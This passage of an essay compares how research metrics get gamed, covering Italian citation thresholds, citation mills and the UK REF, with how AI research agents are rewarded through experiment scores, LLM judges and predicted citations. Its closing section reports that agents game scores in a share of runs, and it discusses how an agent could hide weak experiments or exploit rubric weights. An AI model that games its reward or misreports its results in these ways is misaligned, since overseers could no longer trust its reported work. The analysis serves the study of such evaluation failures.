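Inwardness is never zero in practice, because researchers in a country naturally use each other's work. It is also higher in larger countries, which have more domestic papers to cite. Baccini and colleagues therefore looked for a change in Italy that comparable countries did not share. They used Scopus data on papers published between 2000 and 2016 in the G10, a group of eleven rich countries.

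Italy's inwardness was 20.62% in 2000, sixth in the group. By 2016 it was 30.73%, the second highest. Nearly all of the unusual growth came in the second half of the period:

| Increase in inwardness, in percentage points | 2000–2008 | 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.82 | 8.29 |
| Germany | 1.69 | 5.47 |
| United Kingdom | 1.45 | 4.40 |
| France | 1.57 | 2.68 |
| United States | 0.14 | 2.87 |

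In 23 of 27 research fields, Italy had the largest increase of any country in the group after 2008. Before then it had been unremarkable in most of them.

International collaboration could also produce the same pattern. The database counted a citation as domestic if the two papers had any country in common, so an American paper citing an Italian-American one added to Italy's inwardness. But Italy had less international collaboration than the other European countries in most years, and its level of collaboration showed no unusual rise. Italian scientists may also have moved into narrower specialties, where they had fewer foreign colleagues to cite them. Baccini and colleagues could not rule this out, but they thought it implausible that nearly every field had specialised at the same time and only in Italy.

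The study counted all citations up to the time it was done, so papers from 2000 had many years to collect them and papers from 2016 had very few. Self-citations tend to arrive sooner than citations from others, so this flaw pushed up inwardness for the most recent papers in every country. Two of the three researchers acknowledged the problem in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* (Baccini and Petrovich, 2023), which gave every paper the same two-year window. With that window, domestic citation rates fell over time in most of the 50 countries examined. The ten-point rise in Italian inwardness is therefore partly an artefact. The gap between Italy and its peers remained after the correction, and Italy was still the only G10 country with an anomalous trend.

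The timing is also hard to explain, because Italy began to diverge around 2010, before the government announced the citation criteria in 2011 and published the details in June 2012. Baccini and colleagues answered that researchers cite papers from earlier years, so a change in citing habits in 2012 also raises the figures for papers published in 2010. This answer fits their first study but is less convincing for the second, in which the figure for 2010 papers includes only citations made in 2010 and 2011. For the policy to have raised that figure, Italian researchers would have had to react to the law itself or to the first announcements. Butler's account of the Australian decline had a similar difficulty.

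### The dispute over self-citation

D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019) responded to the widely reported inwardness study within weeks, in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*. They used a published list of about 106,000 of the world's most-cited scientists in 2017, of whom 2,303 were Italian. For each scientist, they divided self-citations by citations from others. The Italians' ratios were distributed much like those of scientists in Germany, France and Japan, and were no higher than in a companion list covering whole careers. They concluded that self-citation was not a significant problem among Italy's leading scientists.

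That conclusion is compatible with the inwardness study. The thresholds were the medians for ordinary professors, so a scientist on a list of the world's most cited would usually have passed them easily. D'Antuono and Ciavarella suspected that any increase was concentrated among less-cited researchers, whom their data did not include. Even on this list, 48 of the Italians, or 2.08%, had at least as many self-citations as citations from everyone else, compared with 0.21% to 0.56% in the five other countries. Despite the title of their paper, they advised ANVUR to exclude self-citations in future.

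Abramo and colleagues studied the people the rules affected most directly. They tracked how often 15,037 Italian science professors cited their own earlier papers in each new publication. The first papers written in response to the new criteria could have appeared at the start of 2013, and the raw average rose from 1.74 self-citations per publication before that date to 2.00 after it. Some of the rise was innocent, because professors who have published more have more of their own work to cite. After adjusting for this and for field, number of co-authors, specialisation and other factors, the researchers estimated an increase of 9.5%. A version of the model that let the rate vary freely from year to year also showed a jump in 2013, which fits the date of the rules better than the inwardness data do.

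The size of the increase depended on what a professor stood to gain. Assistant and associate professors who had not obtained the qualification in 2012 raised their self-citation rate by 15%. Associate professors who had qualified for the top rank, and so had no further use for the procedure, raised theirs by 3.3%. Full professors could not be promoted any further, yet their rate rose by 9.9%. Some may have wanted to sit on the qualification committees, which in these fields required passing all three thresholds.

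Most professors made only small changes, and 41% did not increase their self-citation rate. Only 22 of the 14,259 professors in the comparison showed an extreme rise. Abramo and colleagues point out that widespread, moderate self-citation mostly raises the thresholds for everyone without really benefiting anyone. Professors who did not join in may still lose, since they face a higher threshold with the same number of citations.

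Peroni and colleagues examined a different sample, 35,673 articles by people who had applied for the qualification in 2012. Self-citation increased after 2012 in 21 of 24 disciplines, and markedly in ten. This supports the same conclusion, although all the articles came from one publisher and the study adjusted for fewer other influences.

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from how studies define self-citation. Abramo and colleagues count one only when a professor cites a paper he or she helped write. Many other studies count one whenever the two papers share any author, so a researcher's self-citation count also rises when a co-author cites their joint work. On the broader definition, one Italian researcher on the list of most-cited scientists had a self-citation rate of 92%, largely because she had written nearly all her papers with a colleague who cited himself heavily. A manual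 check of her own references put her rate below 25%. For Norwegian science as a whole, the broader definition gives a rate of 21% and the narrower one 11%.

Inwardness is broader still and has a different denominator, the total citations a country receives. It can therefore rise because foreigners cite the country less, even if its own researchers cite as they did before. Abramo and colleagues also object that it includes scientists in companies and scholars in the humanities, to whom the citation thresholds did not apply.

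A rough calculation shows how far apart the results are. If a fifth of the citations to Italian papers came from their own authors, as in Norway on the broader definition, a 9.5% increase in those citations would raise Italy's inwardness by about one and a half percentage points. But between 2008 and 2016, Italy's inwardness rose by about three points more than Germany's and four more than Britain's. Citation clubs could account for the difference, and so could self-citation by researchers who were not yet professors, but nobody has measured how much either contributed.

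There is good evidence that Italian professors responded to the thresholds, because those with the most to gain generally changed most. The evidence is much weaker on how many of the extra references were illegitimate, since some researchers may simply have credited their earlier work more carefully. The reform may also have achieved some of its aims. Abramo and colleagues complain that critics examine only the gaming, and two of the group found in other work that far fewer unproductive scholars became professors after the reform.

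### Does the h-index still track reputation?

The Italian studies show that researchers changed how they cite, but a measure can still rank people sensibly despite some gaming. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, tested whether the h-index still does. They took the 1,000 most-cited researchers they could identify in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics) and collected the major awards each had won, from Nobel Prizes to membership of national academies. For every year from 1990, they ranked the researchers in each field by h-index and, separately, by number of awards, using only the citations and awards that existed by then.

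They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, a statistic based on whether both rankings put each pair of researchers in the same order. A value of 1 means the rankings agree on every pair, and 0 means they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. If there are no ties, a value of 0.34 means they agree on about two-thirds of pairs.

| Correlation with awards | Earlier value | Value in 2019 |
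|---|---|---|
| h-index, physics | 0.34 (2010) | 0.00 |
| h-index, average of the four fields | 0.27 (1989) | 0.16 |
| h-index with citations divided among authors, average of the four fields | 0.28 (1989) | 0.32 |

In physics the correlation had stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 for twenty years before it disappeared. The correlations in the other fields fell less and were still between 0.20 and 0.27 in 2019. The h-index also became worse at predicting awards five years ahead. The average correlation fell from 0.32 for predictions made in 2004 to 0.24 for those made in 2014.

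Koltun and Hafner connect the decline to growing numbers of authors. Large physics collaborations put every member's name on every paper, and each member receives full credit for all the citations. The highly cited physicists in the sample averaged 78 co-authors per paper in 1994 and 952 in 2019. These teams explain only part of the decline, because the h-index also declined among researchers who averaged 100 co-authors or fewer. When Koltun and Hafner divided each paper's citations by its number of authors before computing the index, the decline disappeared. That adjustment does little about self-citation, which suggests that the growth in co-authors was the larger problem.

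This makes the result a weaker example of gaming than it first appears. Particle physicists would work in huge teams even if nobody computed their h-index, because their experiments require it. The pattern is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call an extremal failure, because team sizes are far outside their earlier range. Rewards for citations may have encouraged some of the growth in the number of authors per paper, especially in fields with smaller teams, but the study did not test this.

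The sample may also understate how well the h-index works in ordinary use, because everyone in it was already among the most cited in their field, and ranking such people is harder than separating them from everyone else. Awards are a proxy for good research too, and a consortium of 3,000 physicists may do excellent work that earns prizes for only two or three of them. A committee comparing applicants for a first academic job could still learn something from an h-index, though in a field with very large teams it would learn more by dividing the citations among the authors.

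### Citation clubs, bought citations and borrowed affiliations

Authors who cite themselves can add only as many citations as their own papers have room for. A group whose members cite one another can add more, and these citations look like the independent approval that the measure is meant to record. In 2017, Indonesia's research ministry introduced a national index that combined papers, citations and the h-index, and used it in decisions about grants, promotions and pay. Baccini and Petrovich cite a report that several of the top scorers had inflated their results, some by forming networks whose members cited one another. Journals can also trade citations, and in 2013 *Nature* exposed a group of Brazilian journals that had done so.

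Researchers can also pay for citations. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* (2025) describes "citation mills", businesses that raise a customer's citation count, often through artificial networks of papers that cite each other. They work alongside paper mills, which sell fabricated papers or places on an author list. In an analysis of 416 papers that journals retracted in 2022, over 90% came from three Chinese paper mills, and more than 40% cited one another.

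These references help the mills sell their product. According to *Fake publications in biomedical science* (2025), some mills bribe editors with a payment for each paper they accept and a "citation booster", an offer to cite the editor's journal in the mill's other papers. The researchers knew of at least twelve such approaches. Editors disclosed two, and a publisher acknowledged the other ten on condition of anonymity. Twelve cases are too few to show how common the practice is, but many papers could carry such citations. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (2026) puts suspected paper-mill output at more than 400,000 papers over twenty years. *Beyond genuine collaboration* (2026) reports estimates for biomedicine ranging from 3% to 15% of the literature, depending on the field and how strict the detection method is.

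International rankings credit a university with the citations of researchers who list it as an employer. A university can therefore raise its score without any new citations by persuading a highly cited scientist at another institution to list it too. Universities in Saudi Arabia drew early criticism for recruiting outside researchers in this way. The citations may be genuine, but they reflect work done mostly elsewhere.

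### When the judges have a stake

A citation count is informative because it combines many separate judgements. One scientist may cite a weak paper out of friendship or overlook a strong one, but if a hundred scientists decide independently, most of these errors cancel out. They cancel much less when the judgements are linked. In the simplest statistical model, n judgements whose errors have a correlation of r with each other are as informative as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred citations are as informative as about nine independent ones. The formula understates the distortion from citation clubs, because it assumes that errors are as likely to lower a score as to raise it, while club members' errors tend to raise it.

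In Italy, the researchers giving citations also needed them to meet the thresholds. Adding a reference takes almost no effort, and the favor might be returned, so the thresholds gave researchers a new reason to coordinate. Collecting more citations does not solve this problem if they come from people with the same incentive. An LLM judge trained on citations would have the same problem, because it would learn from the same record.

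Researchers seem to respond more strongly when citations affect them more directly. Baccini and Petrovich found unusual domestic citation trends in twelve of the 50 countries they studied, including Italy, Indonesia, Russia and Saudi Arabia. All twelve had introduced direct or indirect rewards for publications and citations, and in several of them the rewards affected individual pay or promotion. Belgium, Croatia and Sweden also used citations to evaluate universities, but their trends were normal. A researcher there who traded citations would have gained very little from a slightly larger university budget.

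This comparison is suggestive at best, because Baccini and Petrovich looked closely at the twelve countries' policies after identifying the anomalies and did not examine the other 38 in the same detail. China is a difficult case, because its universities paid researchers directly for papers, yet its rate of author self-citation fell. Those payments mostly rewarded publication in indexed journals, though, so Chinese researchers had less to gain from citing themselves than Italians who were a few citations short of a professorship.

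## Choosing the measure: periodic judgement by expert panels

An expert who reads a paper can notice that its authors have split one result into three papers, or that a much-cited idea has little substance. Since 1986, panels of academics in the United Kingdom have graded research from each university every few years, and the grades determine much of that university's research funding. Universities have adapted to the rules about which staff, work and dates count, and the funders have repeatedly changed those rules in response. There is reasonable evidence that universities published more under this system, but not that individual researchers became more productive.

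### How grades become money

In 1982 Britain's university funding committee cut research money unevenly, by up to 30% at some universities. The universities complained that the cuts were opaque and favoured the traditional elite (Arnold, Simmonds and colleagues, 2018, *Review of the Research Excellence Framework*). Before the next allocation, in 1986, the committee asked panels to judge the universities' research. By 1992 the panels' grades determined about 90% of institutional research funding, which universities can spend as they see fit. The exercise was called the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) until 2008 and has been called the Research Excellence Framework (REF) since 2014.

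For REF 2014, each university chose which researchers to submit, usually with four publications or other outputs per researcher from the previous six years. It also sent case studies of its research's impact outside academia and a description of its research environment. Outputs made up 65% of the result, impact 20% and environment 15%. Thirty-six subject panels graded the work from 1* (recognised nationally) to 4* (world-leading), then published a profile for each department showing how much of its work had reached each grade.

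A department's funding depended on the number of researchers it submitted, the cost of its subject and its grades. Sayer (2015), in *Why did the 2014 REF cost three times as much*, describes how the English funding council changed the formula to favour the highest grades more strongly. In 2010–11 it stopped paying for 2* work and raised the value of a 4* output from seven-thirds to three times that of a 3* output. In 2015, after the results were published, it raised the ratio to four.

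Publication formulas give researchers an incentive to publish more papers, and the limit on outputs removed it. A researcher who already had four strong papers gained nothing from a fifth, and splitting a strong paper into weaker ones would have lowered the grade.

### Leaving people out

The rules gave universities a reason to leave weaker researchers out of their submissions. Suppose a department of ten researchers is judged only on its outputs, and three produce 4* work, five produce 3* and two produce 2*. At the 2014 weights, the department earns 3 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 14 units of money. If it leaves out the two weakest researchers, it still earns 14 units, but its average grade rises from 3.1 to about 3.4. Newspapers and universities ranked departments by this average, and Hicks had found that universities competed mainly for prestige.

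Cardiff University announced that it had leapt to fifth place in REF 2014, but Sayer points out that it had submitted only 62% of its eligible staff. Many universities ran two or three mock exercises to decide which staff to submit. Exclusion could affect a researcher's career. Arnold and colleagues found that many academics reported threats of sanctions for poor performance, and that universities used or threatened transfers to teaching-only contracts.

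The economist Nicholas Stern reviewed the exercise for the government in 2016. EPC's *Lord Stern’s Review of the Research Excellence Framework* lists his first recommendation as submitting all research-active staff. The funders adopted a version of this rule for REF 2021, and the number of staff submitted rose from 52,000 to 76,000. Universities kept some discretion because they still decided which staff had "significant responsibility for research", a category that excluded anyone on a teaching-only contract.

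An AI agent that chooses which of its experiments to submit for grading has the same incentive to leave out the weak ones. Stern's remedy should be easier to enforce if the agent works on computers that the developer controls, because the developer can then record every experiment. A research funder has to rely on each university's account of who its researchers are.

### Hiring before the census, and choosing a panel

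REF 2014 gave all the credit for a researcher's work to the university that employed them on a single date at the end of October 2013. A university that hired a productive professor that month could submit six years of research it had done nothing to support. Arnold and colleagues report that assessments of this kind create a transfer market for researchers with highly graded work. The country gains little when credit for a finished paper moves from one British university to another.

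Stern recommended that outputs should not move with the researcher. The funders have approached this in stages, which Coe, in *Everything you need to know about REF 2029*, compares:

| Rule | REF 2014 | REF 2021 | REF 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose work counts | Staff chosen by the university | All staff with significant responsibility for research | Any output with a substantive link to the university |
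| Outputs per researcher | Usually four | One to five | None to five |
| Credit when a researcher moves | New employer | Both employers | The university with the substantive link, with exceptions for long works |

The exceptions are a concession to people such as historians, who may spend years on a book and then want to take it to a new job.

Universities could also choose which panel would read their work. The number submitting to the economics panel fell from 60 in 1992 to 28 in 2014, while universities submitted more economists to the business and management panel. *Performance-based research funding* (Banal-Estañol, Jofre-Bonet and colleagues, 2023) cites research suggesting that the business panel would probably have graded the same work more generously. It also follows six universities that left the economics panel between 2008 and 2014. The share of these universities' economics papers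 published in top journals fell relative to a comparison group, and their business research did not improve to compensate. But the six had received the lowest economics grades in 2008, so they may already have been losing interest in the subject.

### Publishing before the deadline

A periodic exercise rewards work that is finished before the deadline. Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues (2023), in *Short-term incentives of research evaluations*, analysed 3,597,272 publications by UK researchers, covering the assessment exercises of 1996, 2001, 2008 and 2014. Papers published shortly before a deadline received fewer citations and appeared in journals with lower impact factors than those published shortly after. Both trends reversed abruptly once the deadline had passed.

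Groen-Xu and the chemist Peter Coveney gave the sizes of these effects in an article for Times Higher Education. Researchers published 4% more journal papers before deadlines than in the years after them, and the papers from before deadlines received 5% fewer citations over the following five years. The differences were larger in the work that universities submitted for assessment. It included 29% more journal papers and 60% more books from the submission year, and the citation gap was 16%. Papers from just before a deadline were also more likely to be retracted.

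An earlier version of the study used only submitted work, about 400,000 outputs from the exercises of 2008 and 2014. Steven Hill, then head of research policy at the English funding council, objected that universities select what they submit. They can pick older papers that have already proved popular but have to guess about recent ones, so the recent papers will turn out worse on average even if nobody rushed. Groen-Xu, Teixeira and colleagues replied that the recent papers had also appeared in lower-ranked journals, a fact the universities knew when they chose them.

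The later, larger dataset is better evidence because it includes papers whether or not a university submitted them. Its citation gap is only about a third as large. Selection therefore probably explains much of the difference among submitted papers, and the 5% figure is the better guide to how researchers behaved. Queen Mary's *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research, new study shows* reports that the same researchers published more steadily in years they spent outside the UK, so the normal timing of their projects can't fully explain the pattern.

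A 5% gap in citations is small, and citations are an imperfect guide to quality. The larger worry is that the REF deters researchers from starting some projects at all. Groen-Xu and Coveney report that academics at leading institutions told them they felt discouraged from entering new areas because results would take too long for the next REF. That is anecdotal, but the data are consistent with it. The quality of the journals researchers published in varied more just after a deadline, as one would expect if they took more risks when they had more time. Groen-Xu and colleagues suggested longer assessment periods for slower fields. They also thought the effect might shrink if individual researchers no longer had to supply a fixed number of outputs, a change that REF 2021 began and REF 2029 completes.

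### Did researchers become more productive?

Publications rose in both Britain and the United States during the REF 2014 period, although the United States has no comparable exercise. Banal-Estañol and colleagues therefore used American universities as a comparison to estimate what the REF added. They collected 145,536 papers in economics and business, published between 2001 and 2014, from 81 British and 121 American universities. For each British university, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of American universities whose combined record from 2001 to 2008 closely matched its own. They compared the two from 2009 to 2014. If the REF had made no difference, the British university should have continued to resemble its synthetic control.

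| Estimated effect per university, 2009–2014 | All UK universities | Russell Group | Other universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | +41.4* | +59.7* | +36.0 |
| Publications in top journals | +10.9 | +39.1* | +5.8 |
| Publications per author | +0.05 | +0.26 | −0.05 |

*\* Statistically significant at the 5% level. The Russell Group is an association of 24 research-intensive universities.*

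The average British university published about 41 more papers over the six years than its synthetic control. That is about seven a year, or roughly a tenth of the average annual output of universities in the sample. The number of papers per author did not change significantly, because the number of authors had grown too. The researchers concluded that universities had responded by hiring more academics rather than by helping existing ones publish more and better work. Hiring more people may be a sensible use of money, but an incentive scheme is supposed to improve productivity.

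The size of the gain is uncertain. A simpler method, which compares average changes in the two countries, put it at about 21 papers a year, three times the main estimate, though it also found no gain per author. Nearly half of the gain in the main analysis came in 2014, after the submission deadline. Some of those papers would have been accepted before the deadline or just missed it, but the timing doesn't quite match the slump that Groen-Xu and colleagues found after deadlines. The data stop in 2014, so they can't show whether the gain lasted.

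The study also covered only two related subjects, and measured only what REF 2014 added to the milder exercise before it. The citation impact of British research was declining when the exercises began but has risen since 1989. Arnold and colleagues think the exercises probably contributed to the rise, but they found no solid statistical evidence of this.

### What the exercise costs

The cost of the exercise almost doubled from £246 million in 2014 to £471 million in 2021, according to Times Higher Education's *Cost of REF doubled to £471 million for 2021 exercise* (2023). UKRI's *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published* breaks down the 2021 figure. Universities spent £430 million, 91% of the total, on preparing their submissions. The funding bodies spent £17 million, and the time of the panel members who read the research cost £24 million, about 5% of the total.

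The 2021 REF cost between 3% and 4% of the money to be allocated using its results, compared with about 12% for project grants. By that standard the REF is a cheap way to allocate money, although a publication formula would be cheaper.

The reason for the increase in cost is less clear. An official review of REF 2014 reported that universities mainly blamed the new impact case studies. Sayer replied that even without the case studies, universities' costs had risen from £66 million in 2008 to £157 million, and argued that the main cause was the time spent deciding which researchers to leave out. If he was right, the exercise should have become cheaper when universities had to submit all their researchers. Instead, the cost per person submitted rose from about £4,700 to £6,200, though the estimation method also changed, which makes the two figures hard to compare. Universities still had to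 choose each person's best work, and senior academics spent much of their time on that choice.

Universities spend a lot on presenting their research in impact case studies. Each case study describes, in a set template, how a piece of research affected the world outside academia. Times Higher Education reported that universities spent £141 million preparing impact statements for REF 2021. The panels reviewed 6,781 case studies, by Technopolis Group's count, so each cost an average of about £21,000. The university picks its most persuasive examples, gathers the evidence and writes the account. A panel that knows the impact only through this account will have trouble telling whether the result was good or just well described.

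There is some direct evidence that documentation affects scores. Coe reports that when the funders piloted a new assessment of research culture for REF 2029, larger institutions scored better simply because they had more evidence to draw on. An AI agent can write a polished account of its results at almost no cost, so a panel or LLM judge that scores the account would be even easier to influence.

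### Borrowed names in Italy

Panels can't tell who did the work by reading a paper, so Italian universities could gain by adding an inactive professor's name to a paper that a colleague didn't need to submit. In the 2004–2010 assessment, panels scored each work by its estimated place in world research. A work in the top fifth earned 1 point, the next fifth 0.8, the next tenth 0.5, and the bottom half nothing. A missing work lost the university half a point, so adding the name could gain it up to 1.5 points, and even a paper that scored nothing gained it half a point.

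Abramo and colleagues base their suspicions on modest figures. Of 20,512 science professors, 1,208 had published nothing during the assessment period, and 676 of those published something between 2012 and 2016. They compared these 676 with 990 who had published throughout. The newly active professors wrote 32.8% of their papers only with co-authors from their own university, compared with 25.7% for the other group. The share was 77.4% at the universities of Udine and Calabria, but each had only 31 papers by newly active professors.

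There is also a plausible innocent explanation, which is that someone returning to research after seven years will find it easiest to work with nearby colleagues. Some clearly did their own work, since 2.6% of the newly active professors' papers had a single author, compared with 1.5% in the other group. The revival was also not large overall, since 3.3% of all the professors started publishing again while 2.9% stopped. Much of this movement could have been ordinary turnover. Abramo and colleagues say only that the pattern makes suspicion legitimate. They recommend dividing the credit for each paper among its authors, as Norway's formula did.

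The stakes in Italy have since grown. Research Professional News' *Study suggests advent of assessment drove “anomalous” national citation patterns* reports that the third assessment, completed in 2023, helped distribute up to 30% of universities' basic budgets.

### Are panels worth it?

Panels can recognise novelty, which no formula includes, and they can allow for the habits of each field. A panel of engineers or historians can judge a technical report or book that a publication index may miss.

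This argument assumes that the panels read carefully. In REF 2014, 934 academic assessors worked an average of 533 hours each and had 191,950 outputs to grade. Sayer calculates that this allowed about 2.6 hours per output, before subtracting time for meetings, case studies and other material. He estimates that if two people read each output, each had less than an hour. That may be enough for a short paper in a familiar field, but not for a long book. People outside the panel also can't check a grade the way they could check a count.

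Critics also argue that panels of established academics favour conventional work. Arnold and colleagues found evidence of this in economics and innovation studies, where mainstream panel members and universities' lists of approved journals tended to drive out other approaches. But they found no evidence that panels graded interdisciplinary work unfairly. Universities submitted less of it than they produced, which suggests managers were avoiding work they expected a panel to dislike. Such avoidance can make research more conservative even if panels grade fairly.

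Panel members also have a stake in the results, because they come from the universities under assessment and a high share of 4* grades makes their field look strong. Groen-Xu and Coveney dismiss the rising share of top grades as "marking your own homework". Better research or better selection of what to submit could produce the same trend.

The concentration of funding that critics complain about is partly intentional, because the exercise was designed to give more to the best performers. In 2015–16 the top ten universities received over half of the quality-related funding, and the Russell Group received 71%. Arnold and colleagues note that after RAE 2008 this money was slightly less concentrated than research funding from other sources, so abolishing the exercise would not necessarily spread money more widely. The synthetic-control study does suggest that REF 2014 widened the gap in top-journal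 papers. But Banal-Estañol and colleagues summarise studies of Italy and New Zealand which found that differences between universities narrowed over successive exercises, partly because weaker universities replaced staff. Concentration probably depends more on how steeply a formula rewards the top grade than on whether panels assign the grades.

### The exercises in 2026

Australia and New Zealand have both decided to end their panel exercises. In 2010 Australia replaced its publication formula with a panel-based assessment, Excellence in Research for Australia, which it ended after the 2018 round. New Zealand had used panels since 2003, but it cancelled the round planned for 2026 and chose to replace the scheme.

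The British government paused preparations for the next exercise in September 2025 but restarted them that December. REF 2029 (2026) published its final guidance on 11 November 2026. Universities must submit by November 2028, and the results will inform the allocation of about £2 billion a year. Outputs will count for 55%, impact for 25% and a new element called "strategy, people and research environment" for 20%.

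The funders originally promised a short questionnaire for the new element, to limit the burden. Haldane (2026), in *Does the final shape of REF 2029 answer its culture critics?*, notes that universities must now write a 10,000-word statement for the whole institution and another for each subject unit. The rules also forbid panel members to use AI to judge quality. Salmon (2026), in *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?*, reports on a conference where several speakers doubted that this ban could last and many agreed that the exercise after 2029 should look quite different. Catriona Firth of Research England, the English funder, said that Research England would not adopt a radically different method until it had tested the method and researchers widely regarded it as robust.

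## What AI researchers are rewarded for, and how they have gamed it

A developer who wants an AI agent to do good research has to choose what to reward, as research funders did. Developers now use scores computed from experiments, grades from LLM judges and predictions of how often a paper will be cited. Several groups have counted how often agents game measured scores, and the rates run from under 1% of runs to over 75%, depending on the model and the task. Two projects report agents that take fewer shortcuts, but their evidence comes from small or hand-picked samples.

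### Scores from experiments

AI research suits automatic scoring because its experiments run on computers and usually produce a number. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model writes and rewrites programs. The system ranks these programs with tests designed for each problem (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, *Autonomous Research Agents*, 2026).

A simpler version is autoresearch, an open-source project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. Its agent tries to improve the code that trains a small language model. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) prints instructions adapted from autoresearch that tell the agent to work in a loop. The agent edits the code, saves the change, runs the experiment and reads the score. It keeps the change if the score improved and otherwise restores the previous version. It then logs the attempt and starts again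 without asking anyone whether to continue. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes other systems that keep a tree or a population of versions and choose which to develop further.

An experiment score can arrive within the hour and depends on what the code does, while the citations that research funders have used take years to arrive and depend on other people's choices. But the score is still a proxy. In one problem, the goal was to train a small language model quickly, but Si and colleagues fixed the training time at 25 minutes and rewarded a low error at the end, which kept the experiments to a similar length. The proxy worked reasonably well there. The best idea from their evolutionary search cut the time needed to reach a target error from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although the best human solution took 2.1. They did not test whether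 the ideas would also help a larger model or work on other data, which would matter more to anyone who wanted to use them.

The score also rewards luck. On the mathematics problem, the researchers credited each idea with the highest accuracy it reached at any point during training, and each search produced 500 ideas. The top-scoring idea will usually have been partly lucky, which is the regressional effect that Traag described in small journals.

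Two standard tricks came to dominate the trained model's ideas. One replaces a component of the network with an older alternative, and the other averages the network's weights over several points in training. The team tried showing the model its earlier ideas, rewarding length and penalising similarity. None of these remedies produced a clear gain in the first rounds, so it stopped the runs early. The human counterpart is an academic who avoids a new area because the results might miss the next REF.

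Evolutionary search had this problem too, but less severely. Two of the three models that Si and colleagues tried stopped improving early. The best mathematics result combined a simplified version of the standard training algorithm with careful tuning of its settings, a useful but modest advance.

### An LLM judge with a rubric

Many research tasks do not produce a single number worth maximising. One is replication, which means repeating a published experiment to see whether the result holds. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to do this, using an LLM judge's grades as the reward.

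In each task, Faraday gets a paper with one figure removed. It has an hour, and a seventh of a high-end processor, to redo the experiment and draw the figure. The full experiment often would not fit within these limits, so Faraday's task is to run the most faithful smaller version. The team made 310 tasks from 100 papers. It trained Faraday on the 242 tasks from machine-learning papers and tested it on the 68 from papers that apply AI to other sciences. Faraday is a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, and it directs a much larger coding agent, GPT-5.5, that writes much of the code.

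Before training, another language model wrote a rubric, or marking scheme, for each task. It could not see the missing figure, so that the rubric would concentrate on the paper's claims instead of details such as the range of an axis. The judge, which also runs on GPT-5.5, can see the original figure, Faraday's code and a record of everything Faraday did. It has ten minutes to examine them and can rerun the code. It then gives a score between 0 and 1 on each of five criteria:

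1. How closely the new figure matches the original.
2. How well the replication supports the paper's scientific claim.
3. Whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes.
4. Whether the agent made good use of its computing budget.
5. Whether the agent acted with scientific integrity, which means following its instructions and not cheating.

The average of the five is the score for the run, and the training reward is the mean of three separate judgings.

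Falck and colleagues hid the rubric from Faraday during training to encourage good replications in general and to stop the agent from writing to the criteria, as British universities can with the REF's published guidance. This removes the easiest way to game the rubric. However, training still makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so Faraday could learn habits that the judge scores highly without ever seeing the rubric.

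The equal weights are another possible weakness. An agent that scored 0 for integrity and 0.9 on the other four criteria would average 0.72, slightly more than an honest agent that scored 0.7 on all five. A judge that noticed cheating would probably lower the other scores too, but the formula doesn't require this.

The team checked the judge against people. Twenty experts, who had PhDs or were working towards them, produced 117 rankings of replication attempts for £150 a task. The team measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the statistic that Koltun and Hafner used to compare the h-index with awards:

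| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Share of pairs in the same order, if no ties |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and human expert | 0.19 | 60% |
| Two human experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Two runs of the judge | 0.66 | 83% |

The judge agreed with the experts a little less than they agreed with each other. Agreement may be better on ordinary tasks, because the team had chosen tasks on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed most. But the simpler judge, which used the same general instructions for every task, scored 0.15, so the detailed rubrics brought the judge only slightly closer to human opinion. They did make it much more consistent, which helps training because a model learns little from a noisy reward. Averaging three judgings, though, cannot correct a preference that appears in all of them.

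The judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, the kind Faraday had trained on, and on 60% of the held-out tasks. Experts also examined 41 cases in which the judge had given Faraday a clear advantage, and they preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29, about twice as many as expected by chance. This supports the judge's scores for Faraday's best work. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that people would prefer Faraday on average, because the cases were not a random sample.

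### Predicted citations

An agent's new idea has no citations yet, and a developer can't wait years for them before updating a model. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore trained one model, Scientific Judge, to predict which papers other researchers would cite. They then used its predictions to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas.

They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million preprints. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and had similar dates, but one had significantly more citations. This matching keeps differences in age or field from explaining the difference in citations.

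Scientific Judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks the one it predicts has more citations. During training it received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers tested it on 1,000 further pairs, showing it each pair in both orders and counting an answer as correct only if it was right both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%. The most accurate version of the judge scored 82.7%, compared with 69.7% for the same model before training and 81.6% for GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model.

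The judge seems to have learned something that applies beyond its training data. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, a year later than any it had trained on, and 88.5% at predicting which of two conference submissions had better review scores. To check whether it was merely recognising fashionable topics or famous laboratories, the researchers tested it on pairs of papers matched by topic and pairs linked to the same academic. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. But the judge predicts popularity among scientists, with whatever biases their citations contain.

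Scientific Thinker starts from a highly cited paper and writes a group of ideas for follow-up studies, each with a title and abstract. The judge compares every idea in the group with every other, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of eight, for example, an idea that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or about 0.71. Training then makes the model more likely to propose the kinds of idea that win. The judge used in this stage was a smaller version with 77.3% accuracy.

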